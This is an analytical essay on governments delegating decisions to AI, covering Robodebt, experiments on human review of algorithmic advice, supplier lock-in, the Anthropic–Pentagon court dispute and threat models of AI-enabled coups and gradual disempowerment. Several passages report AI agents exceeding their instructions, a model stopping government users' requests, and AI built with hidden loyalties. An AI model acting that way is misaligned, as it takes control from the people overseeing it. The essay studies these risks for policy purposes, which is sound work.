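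An agency could still use an algorithm it cannot fully explain if it has good evidence about the results, just as drug regulators approve some medicines without knowing exactly how they work because trials show that patients improve. Arkansas could neither explain its algorithm nor detect its mistakes, and the failure to detect them did more harm. Officials would have noticed the amputee's case if they had compared the algorithm's awards with nurses' assessments of the same people.

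### What reviewers do with bad advice

Experiments can test reviewers more directly, because researchers know which recommendations are wrong. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three in the Netherlands for *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group being civil servants. Participants made a hypothetical decision about teachers' jobs. They received advice from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that cast doubt on it. They followed the algorithm no more readily than the expert. In the second experiment, people were more likely to follow advice from either source when it matched ethnic stereotypes. The civil servants did not show this pattern, perhaps because the childcare scandal had recently made them wary of stereotyping.

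These results count against the idea that officials have a special trust in machines. They do not show that officials resist bad advice, since people may defer too much to both algorithms and experts. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. The paper also summarises a medical experiment in which wrong advice reduced accuracy whether doctors believed it came from an AI or a person.

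How often people follow a wrong suggestion varies greatly with the task and the setting. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants identified something themselves before seeing an AI recommendation. Members of the public abandoned their own answer for a wrong one at a rate of 9.0 per cent, and cadets at the US Military Academy at 3.9 per cent. Committing to an answer first may have protected both groups. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI had suggested. Participants corrected fewer wrong labels if they liked AI or if a correction took extra effort. In a benefits office, overruling the software nearly always takes more effort than agreeing with it.

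People who notice an error do not always correct it either. *EduPanel* (2026) asked education experts to check an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, after falsifying some of the ratings. The experts caught 44 per cent of the planted errors (55 per cent of the largest and 29 per cent of the smallest) and wrongly objected to 10 per cent of the correct ratings. They seldom changed their own ratings, even when they recognised that the AI's output was bad. This was mostly harmless here, but the study shows that people's stated agreement with a machine reveals little about what they will do next.

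AI can also improve human review. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for reviewers of default judgments, which courts issue when someone sued for a debt does not respond. The assistant pointed reviewers to the relevant passages in the documents. It raised their average accuracy by 6 per cent, cut the time they spent on each legal requirement by more than 25 per cent, and reduced their errors in checking one of the sums owed by 62 per cent. It works because reviewers can check its claims against the original documents in a few seconds. Many Robodebt recipients also never responded, so a similar tool could have helped officials find the cases that lacked proper evidence.

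### How errors get past review

A reviewer can correct a wrong decision only if it reaches her, she notices the error and she manages to fix it. The chance of a correction is the product of the probabilities of these three steps. Suppose an agency makes 1,000 wrong decisions and half of them reach a reviewer. If she notices 44 per cent of those errors, as the education experts did, and corrects 80 per cent of the ones she notices, the agency will fix 176 decisions (500 × 0.44 × 0.8). The other 824 will stand, even though the agency can truthfully say that it has human oversight.

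*Beyond accuracy* (2026), which examines how public bodies establish that an AI system is fit for use, says that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers. If software sends people only the cases it marks as uncertain, nobody sees the mistakes it makes with high confidence. Training reviewers improves only how they handle the cases they receive.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates error checking in SNAP, the American food-benefit programme. When the AI missed some of the errors it was able to detect, 17 jurisdictions met a target for payment accuracy if people reviewed only the cases it flagged, and 25 did if people also carried out ordinary reviews of unflagged cases. When the AI caught every error of the kinds it was able to detect, the figures were 21 and 27. The researchers assumed the detection and correction rates rather than measuring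 them in a real office, so the simulation shows how the steps interact but not how well American caseworkers perform.

### Green's case for proof before deployment

Ben Green, of the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that require or encourage human oversight of government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. He also argues that the policies give agencies an excuse to adopt flawed systems, because having an official sign the decisions makes any system seem safe. When something goes wrong, the blame can fall on that official instead of on whoever chose the system. Engin and colleagues also dispute that a formal human presence is enough for accountability.

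Green wants institutions to oversee the decision to use an algorithm. An agency would first have to justify using one for the task. If it planned to rely on human oversight, it would have to show evidence that people could oversee that system effectively. The public or its representatives would then review the case and could refuse permission before the algorithm affected anyone's benefits.

Green's proposal moves the burden of proof to the agency, which has the data and the money to run a test. Australia's department ran pilots but expanded the scheme without properly evaluating them. A public test against real payslips would probably have exposed the averaging error within weeks. Green's approach would delay new systems, and the delay would harm people if officials are currently making worse decisions than those systems would. A small trial in which officials fully check every case could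 produce the evidence while limiting the harm.

Institutions can also fail as individual reviewers do. The Australian Cabinet approved a proposal that hid the legal problem, and the Ombudsman accepted assurances from the department he was investigating. Requiring proof before deployment therefore protects people only if the body judging it can obtain the agency's documents and has no stake in the promised savings. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies be legally required to help the Ombudsman, that an independent body audit automated decisions, and that business rules and algorithms be released so outside experts could examine them.

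### Whether bad policy was to blame

Supporters of delegation can object that none of this counts against capable AI. Robodebt used simple arithmetic, dividing a recipient's annual income evenly across fortnights. Its designers chose to ignore actual fortnightly earnings, and its managers chose to continue after they had been told it was wrong. Dutch officials enforced an extremely harsh rule by hand. A current language model could calculate a recipient's earnings for each fortnight from their payslips and the statute, and would probably flag an annual total as insufficient.

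The objection is largely right about accuracy. Failures such as Robodebt are poor evidence of how many mistakes a well-tested modern system would make. They are better evidence of how governments behave when they expect to save money by not looking closely. A better model would not have removed that motive. If the department had instructed it to average incomes, it might have done so and written each recipient a convincing explanation of a debt they did not owe.

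Automation also removed officials who could have resisted the policy. Under the old procedure, an official who wanted to raise a false debt would have had to look through the file and speak to the person concerned. Some would have complied, as many did in the Netherlands, but others would have asked questions or refused. An AI agent might be built to object to unlawful instructions, but the agency giving the instructions would usually also decide how to configure the agent.

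Some of the software was already complex. The Dutch model learned from data, and the Arkansas algorithm was too complicated for the people who ran it. More capable systems could make both problems harder to find, because a fluent explanation can hide a mistake from a reviewer who reads nothing else. In interviews for *Fault Lines* (2026), a participant from the British public sector described a social worker who had used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment. The summary described something completely different, and she found out only because she read it before using it. This is one anecdote, but a busier colleague could easily have missed the mistake.

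### What scale adds

A mistake in benefits software repeats in every case. When officials make the decisions, one who reads the law correctly may reach a different result from the others and so alert a manager, but a single program produces no such disagreement. Robodebt went from about 1,000 people in a limited trial to 20,000 notices a week in September 2016. At that rate, another 200,000 notices would go out during a ten-week review.

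A shared fault also overwhelms the people who are supposed to correct it, because everyone affected complains at about the same time. Australia's department had planned to need hardly any staff, but had to bring in many temporary workers to deal with enquiries.

A fault that is repeated across many decisions is easier to find with random checks, like those that German tax offices must carry out. If the fault affects 2 per cent of decisions, the chance that a random sample of 150 includes at least one example is 1 − 0.98^150, or about 95 per cent. The agency can then correct every case, as Australia eventually did when it refunded 381,000 people. The same number of scattered human errors would have been far harder to trace. This advantage may be smaller with language models, because they can make a mistake with one phrasing of a letter and not with another.

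The Royal Commission warned that the speed and scale of AI could make future failures even more disastrous, and that their origins would be harder to trace, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. It also accepted that automation "done well" could improve services.

### When review has worked

Australia's tribunal shows what a successful reviewer needs. Its members saw the evidence behind a debt, or the lack of it, had time to consider each case, could cancel the debt, and did not work for the department claiming the money. Review failed afterwards because the department applied each ruling only to the individual case.

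Reviewers inside an agency seldom have that much freedom. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) considers Avola, a decision-support tool. According to its entry in a public register of algorithms, caseworkers have the final say. A participant in the study pointed out that the entry omits caseworkers' working conditions. A caseworker who is short of time may have to justify in writing any departure from the tool's recommendation, and quality-assurance staff then check that justification. Agreeing with the tool requires no explanation. The study presents this as a way the safeguard could fail but did not observe it happening. The American raters of veterans' disabilities worked under similar pressure and almost never overrode their software.

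*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists several remedies. Reviewers can record their own judgement before they see the machine's. They can give reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, which removes the incentive to simply agree. Managers can limit each reviewer's caseload and audit a sample of the cases where the reviewer agreed with the machine. These measures take staff time, so an agency that automated to save money has a reason to drop them once public attention has moved on.

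An agency can find out whether its reviewers are any good by measuring how often they reverse the machine. The bare figure is ambiguous, since a reversal rate of 1 per cent could mean that the machine is excellent or that nobody is reading the files. Adding cases with known answers resolves the ambiguity. If reviewers catch a share *d* of the planted errors and wrongly reverse a share *f* of the correct decisions, and *e* is the machine's true error rate, their overall reversal rate will be:

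*R* = *de* + *f*(1 − *e*), and therefore *e* = (*R* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

Suppose that reviewers performed like the education experts, correcting 44 per cent of errors (*d*) and wrongly reversing 10 per cent of correct decisions (*f*), and that they reversed 12 per cent of ordinary decisions. The machine's error rate would then be about 5.9 per cent. In 1,000 cases, reviewers would correct 26 of the 59 errors, miss 33 and wrongly reverse 94 correct decisions. An agency with these results should improve its review before relying on it. The estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are about as difficult to detect as the real ones.

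Reversals can also show that the same error may affect people who never complained. The Royal Commission recommended that the successor to the benefits tribunal publish important first-level decisions, and that the agency alert senior officials to significant ones. If the Department of Human Services had checked whether the reasoning in its early tribunal defeats applied to every other debt calculated by averaging income, it could have ended Robodebt more than a year earlier.

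## Whether a state can keep control of what it has delegated

Australia's government could stop Robodebt as soon as it decided to, because its own department ran the software. A government that relies on a supplier's AI system might be unable to stop using it if nobody on its staff can do the work and no other company can take over before the next payments are due.

Economists call the party that hands over a task the *principal* and the party that performs it the *agent*. Here, an agent can be a person, a company or an AI system. The relationship goes wrong most easily when the agent knows more than the principal, has its own aims and is hard to replace. A homeowner with a leaking roof faces all three problems. She can't see the damage, the roofer earns more from a bigger repair, and she would struggle to replace him halfway through the job.

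A state that delegates to AI usually has two agents, the supplier and the AI system. The supplier wants revenue, and the system may pursue a goal other than the one officials meant to give it. A good contract helps manage the supplier's incentives but does little to keep the system on the intended goal. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned release of a new model partly because the model had trouble staying within authorised tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal account that Reuters summarised in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. If a state founds an AI-run entity whose rules nobody can amend, it no longer has a principal's powers over that entity.

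### Lessons from the control of agencies

Legislatures have long delegated work to bodies that understand it better than they do. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks to American administrative law for ways to manage such delegation. He writes about using AI to govern AI, such as letting a system propose how dangerous a new model must seem before its developer has to test it fully. But he starts from two problems that also arise in a tax or benefits office. Agencies have more information than the legislators and judges who oversee them, and they sometimes drift from their public purpose, for example because the industry they regulate has won them over.

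When Congress delegates, it must supply an intelligible principle, and it must be explicit if the question is of great importance. Caputo infers that states should delegate to AI only for specific and limited purposes, and that they might treat some areas as non-delegable, such as critical risk thresholds and the military use of autonomous AI. Even there, he would accept design by AI under significant human instruction and oversight. His limit is therefore looser than the non-delegable core that Engin and colleagues propose.

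When nobody can judge the substance of a decision, he also suggests checking how it was made. A court may not know what level of a chemical is safe, but it can find out whether the agency considered all the evidence, answered the public's comments and gave its true reasons rather than ones invented later. Caputo would apply the same checks to AI systems. He thinks techniques for inspecting a model's workings could eventually offer more assurance than anyone gets about a human agency. For now, officials can more easily check whether a model gave reasons than whether those were its true reasons.

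The comparison with agencies is also limited because Congress can threaten an agency's budget and its officials' careers, but with an AI system it can threaten only the supplier. The threat of ending the contract works only while the supplier needs the state's money more than the state needs the system.

### How a task becomes hard to take back

When an agency delegates work to AI systems, it usually loses its skilled staff first. Officials learn on easy cases, but agencies automate those first, so recruits no longer get the practice they need for hard ones. The decline can start before the AI systems are in place. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that when people expect a task to be automated, employers and workers have less reason to invest in the skills it requires.

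Suppose software issues 400,000 tax bills a year with no official involved. If assessors took this work back and spent 20 minutes on each return, it would occupy about 83 of them for a year, or more than 330 if the bills had to go out within three months. Few authorities could find that many trained assessors at short notice.

Records can also make it hard for an agency to change suppliers. The supplier may store files in a format that only its own system can read, and years of small corrections may exist only in its code. With a language model, some of those corrections are in long written instructions that staff have adjusted to suit one model, and another model may respond to them differently.

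The supplier can also change the model while the agency is using it. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* describes Consult, a British government tool that sorts the public's responses to consultations and runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. If OpenAI alters or withdraws that model, officials will have to retest whether Consult still sorts responses the same way. The British technology department calls its partnerships with AI companies "collaborations" rather than "procurement". The label would matter if it led officials to accept weaker terms on notice, price and exit than an ordinary contract would contain.

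British tax collection shows how expensive it can become to depend on a supplier, although the technology was conventional software. In 1994 the Inland Revenue, which then collected income tax, handed its computer systems and many of the staff who ran them to an American company, EDS. Ten years later a contract called Aspire passed the work to a group led by Capgemini. The National Audit Office, which examines government spending, reported in *Managing and replacing the Aspire contract* (2014) that the tax authority had spent £7.9 billion under the contract by March 2014, and that Capgemini and its main partner, Fujitsu, had made £1.2 billion in profit. Most of the money paid for systems that collected tax reliably, so the total doesn't measure the cost of dependence. But the authority had put most of its technology spending into one contract, and it had to rebuild its own expertise before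 it could manage without its suppliers. In 2015 it set up its own technology company and began to take work back.

Agencies stay with expensive suppliers when switching would cost more than it saves. Suppose an agency pays £100 million a year, a rival offers the same service for £80 million, and switching would cost £90 million. If the service has five years left to run, switching would save £100 million, just enough to cover the cost. With four years left, it would save only £80 million, so the agency stays. The current supplier can then keep charging £20 million a year more than its rival, and it profits from making its system harder to leave.

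An agency can limit this dependence by insisting, before it signs a contract, on open file formats, advance notice of changes and help with the handover. If it has staff who can maintain a model with downloadable weights, it can run one on its own computers, where the supplier cannot alter it. Officials can also decide a share of ordinary cases by hand, which preserves their skills and provides random checks that reveal errors in the software.

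The power to switch a system off is less useful without such preparations. Blycha and colleagues argue that AI agents have exceeded their instructions often enough for the danger to be foreseeable, so a responsible public official could not deploy one without limiting its authority and having a way to revoke it. That seems right, but an agency that revokes the authority of its only system for paying pensions will have to restore it within days.

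### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The question of how much power a supplier may keep over its model has reached the American courts. Anthropic's terms prohibited using its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. The Department of War, as the US defence department now calls itself, wanted Anthropic to relax these terms. Anthropic refused, and in March 2026 the department excluded Claude from its supply chain under a 2018 law on risky technology.

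A federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the exclusion by two votes to one on 25 September 2026 (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The majority noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the terms covered a military operation abroad had then left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. The majority therefore accepted that a supplier's influence over its own model can be a security risk.

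The law defines such a risk as the chance that someone may "sabotage" a product, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that this covered only hostile acts. The majority held that a company can manipulate a product without any bad motive, and that the test was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had been concerned with deceptive sabotage. She warned that, on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce limits that the department considers unreasonable. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, shares her concern, though its members have an interest in keeping control of their terms.

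The government's supporters argue from military needs. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier of essential AI creates uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that one of the majority judges called the model "a fundamental black box" during the hearing in May. That worry applies to every large AI model, including those of suppliers that accept all the government's terms.

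A month earlier, the Northern District of California had reached the opposite result on a parallel designation under a different law. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's record "slim" and found that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The appeals court rejected the retaliation claim in its own case, holding that the department had acted because of the refused contract term, not Anthropic's views about regulation.

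Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree. The full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling stands until the full court acts.

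The department has shown that a large buyer can change suppliers quickly. By September it had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic, according to Constantin. It had money and alternative American suppliers. Smaller states may have neither, and they also depend on the government of their supplier's home country. When the United States ordered Anthropic to suspend two models in June, developers in India lost access to them overnight.

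A presidential memorandum that month barred suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying, without the government's approval, a model that American forces depend on. A benefits agency would want a similar rule, so that its software doesn't change the night before payments go out. But in surveillance, the same rule could stop a supplier from withdrawing its model after discovering that officials were using it against journalists. A supplier's restrictions on how its model is used may therefore protect citizens from the state, even though they make the supplier less reliable for the state.

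### Officials who can refuse

Until now, most of that protection has come from people inside government. In September 1972, an aide to President Nixon gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the American tax authority, a list of several hundred supporters of Nixon's election opponent and asked him to investigate them. Walters took the list to the Treasury secretary, who told him to do nothing. Walters locked it in a safe and later gave it to congressional investigators.

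*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that people's reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders has been a crucial check on power throughout history. Even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers. Sufficiently advanced AI could replace these people with systems that obey one leader. Its developers could also give it hidden loyalties, or a few people could gain sole access to its superhuman skill in strategy and hacking. The argument depends on AI that surpasses top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power, well beyond what existed when the paper appeared.

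This check can work even if most officials obey, because an order that needs many people is likely to reach someone who objects. If an unlawful order needs *n* people and each independently has a probability *p* of refusing or disclosing it, the chance that nobody does is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 100 people and a 2 per cent chance that each objects, that is 0.98^100, or about 13 per cent. If 100 copies of one AI system do the work instead, their responses are not independent, so either nearly all of them comply or nearly all refuse.

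One refusal rarely stops a determined leader. In 1973, when Nixon ordered the firing of the prosecutor investigating him, the attorney general and his deputy both left office rather than carry out the order, and the next official in line complied. But their departure alerted the public, and Nixon resigned the following August.

Davidson and colleagues see the greatest danger in the armed forces. They would divide control of military AI so that no single person could command enough of it to stage a coup, and they would have governments buy it from several suppliers in case one had built in a secret loyalty. They also worry about bodies that exist to check the executive, such as electoral commissions, and about cheap AI labour that would let a leader enforce the law selectively against opponents. A tax office could be used for such selective enforcement. Walters had to be asked and could refuse,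 but someone who controls an automated audit filter could add a criterion that in effect selects an opposition party's donors, and no inspector would know why they had received those returns.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of control that requires no coup or malicious actor. They argue that states serve their people reasonably well partly because they depend on them for taxes, for police and soldiers, and for officials who apply laws with human judgement. If AI takes over this work, elections may continue while governments have less and less reason to care about the result. The closest existing case is the "rentier state", which lives on income such as oil revenue and can therefore ignore its taxpayers.

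This danger would arise in an economy where AI earned most of the income. Automating tax assessment alone does not create it, since the money still comes from people's wages and businesses. No single step would need to look harmful. A government could automate its permits, then its courts' paperwork, then its border patrols, and improve each service while citizens lost influence over the government as a whole.

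Oil states are an imperfect guide. Norway has earned large oil revenues for decades and is still a democracy, perhaps because it had strong institutions before it found oil. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind more generally, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for combining uninterrupted progress in AI with the gradual disempowerment of people. If weakening institutions also disrupted the investment and supply chains behind AI, progress might slow before people were fully disempowered. The drift could still happen, but both points make it less certain.

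The two arguments lead to different sets of functions that people should keep.

| Function | To prevent a coup | To prevent gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Driving buses | Software can do it | Software can do it, if people keep enough influence elsewhere |
| Calculating tax under fixed rules | Software can do it, if several people control changes to the rules | As for buses |
| Choosing whom to audit or prosecute | People should see and approve the criteria | People should keep much of the work |
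| Running elections | People should run them | People should run them |
| Policing and defence | No one person should control enough force to seize power | The state should continue to need human police and soldiers |
| Drafting and interpreting laws | People should approve any change that widens a leader's powers | People should do enough of it that citizens can still understand the law |

The argument about coups is easier to turn into rules because it is about particular powers that a leader could abuse. The argument about disempowerment is about the total amount delegated, so a minister can't use it to justify keeping any one bus driver or to decide how much delegation is too much. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking signs of lost influence, such as how complex legislation has become and how large a part AI plays in courts, policymaking and security forces. They acknowledge that nobody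 has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

### Whether AI could refuse instead

Human officials have a poor record of refusing harmful orders. In July 1942 the commander of a German reserve police battalion in occupied Poland told his men to shoot the Jews of a village, but offered to excuse anyone who did not feel up to it. The historian Christopher Browning found that only about a dozen of some 500 men accepted at once, although more dropped out after the killing began. Robodebt's managers and the Dutch benefit officials lost far less by obeying than their victims did. People also take cues from colleagues, so the calculation above is too generous in assuming that each person decides independently. Adding another hundred people changes little if everyone waits for someone else to object first.

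That weakens the case for relying on officials and raises the possibility of building something better. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that developers design AI agents to refuse to break the law even when the person they work for tells them to. They worry most about government agents that would otherwise obey any order, including unlawful ones. Davidson and colleagues make a similar rule one of their main recommendations. Such an agent would have no pension or family to threaten, and if it recognised an unlawful order, all its copies could refuse.

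But an agent has to know what the law requires. Davidson and colleagues ask what it should do in a constitutional crisis, when authorities disagree about what is legal, and how much legal risk it should accept in ordinary work. It may also lack the information to judge. A leader could feed it false reports of an armed uprising, or retrain it on them, more easily than he could deceive thousands of officials who can see events for themselves. An agent that accepted the assurances of the department responsible for Robodebt would have kept issuing debts.

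The larger weakness is that a leader who can replace the agent's instructions can make every copy stop refusing illegal orders at the same time. Law-following AI therefore protects people only if nobody in the executive can change it alone. A legislature could require a court or an independent body to consent to any change, and keep humans in the posts where refusal matters most in case that safeguard fails.

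The Anthropic case shows how such a rule might conflict with a state's demand for reliable suppliers. A legislature could in principle have both by forbidding suppliers to block lawful uses and requiring their models to refuse unlawful ones, but the hardest disputes would be about which uses are lawful, and the department that wants to use the model would often be the first to decide.

### Competition and the call for an international commitment

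A government that wants to keep people in these posts may still feel it has to replace them with AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect states that rely on humans for defence, economic development or regulation to fall behind those that hand more power to AI. They regard limits on AI as stopgaps, because the incentive to get round a limit grows with the benefits it sacrifices, and because limits work badly unless many countries adopt them.

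Competitive pressure to automate varies a great deal between state functions. A country may lose a war because its pilots react more slowly than an enemy's machines, but not because people count its votes or decide whom to prosecute. Competition therefore gives governments little reason to automate elections and courts, but a strong motive to automate the armed forces, where Davidson and colleagues consider loyal machines most dangerous.

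In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about whether humans should hand decision-making power to AI. Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand this power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

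Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and he distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report. All these companies sell AI to governments or compete with firms that do, so their statements are weak evidence of what they would refuse to build. Amodei's distinction is useful for driving a bus, which is a task, and for the work of a parliament, which is governing. It is less useful for issuing a tax bill, which is a task but also exercises the state's power over a citizen.

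On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, "We need to draw a line in the sand..."). He warned that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

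An agreement of this kind is the natural answer to competitive pressure, because each government could keep people in charge without fearing that its rivals were not doing the same. Its value would depend on how it defined control. Britain's tax authority never lost the legal right to replace its computer supplier, but for years it lacked the means. Governments could therefore promise to show regularly that their own staff can run an essential service for a week without its AI system. Foreign inspectors could observe this far more easily than they could establish who really controls a model.
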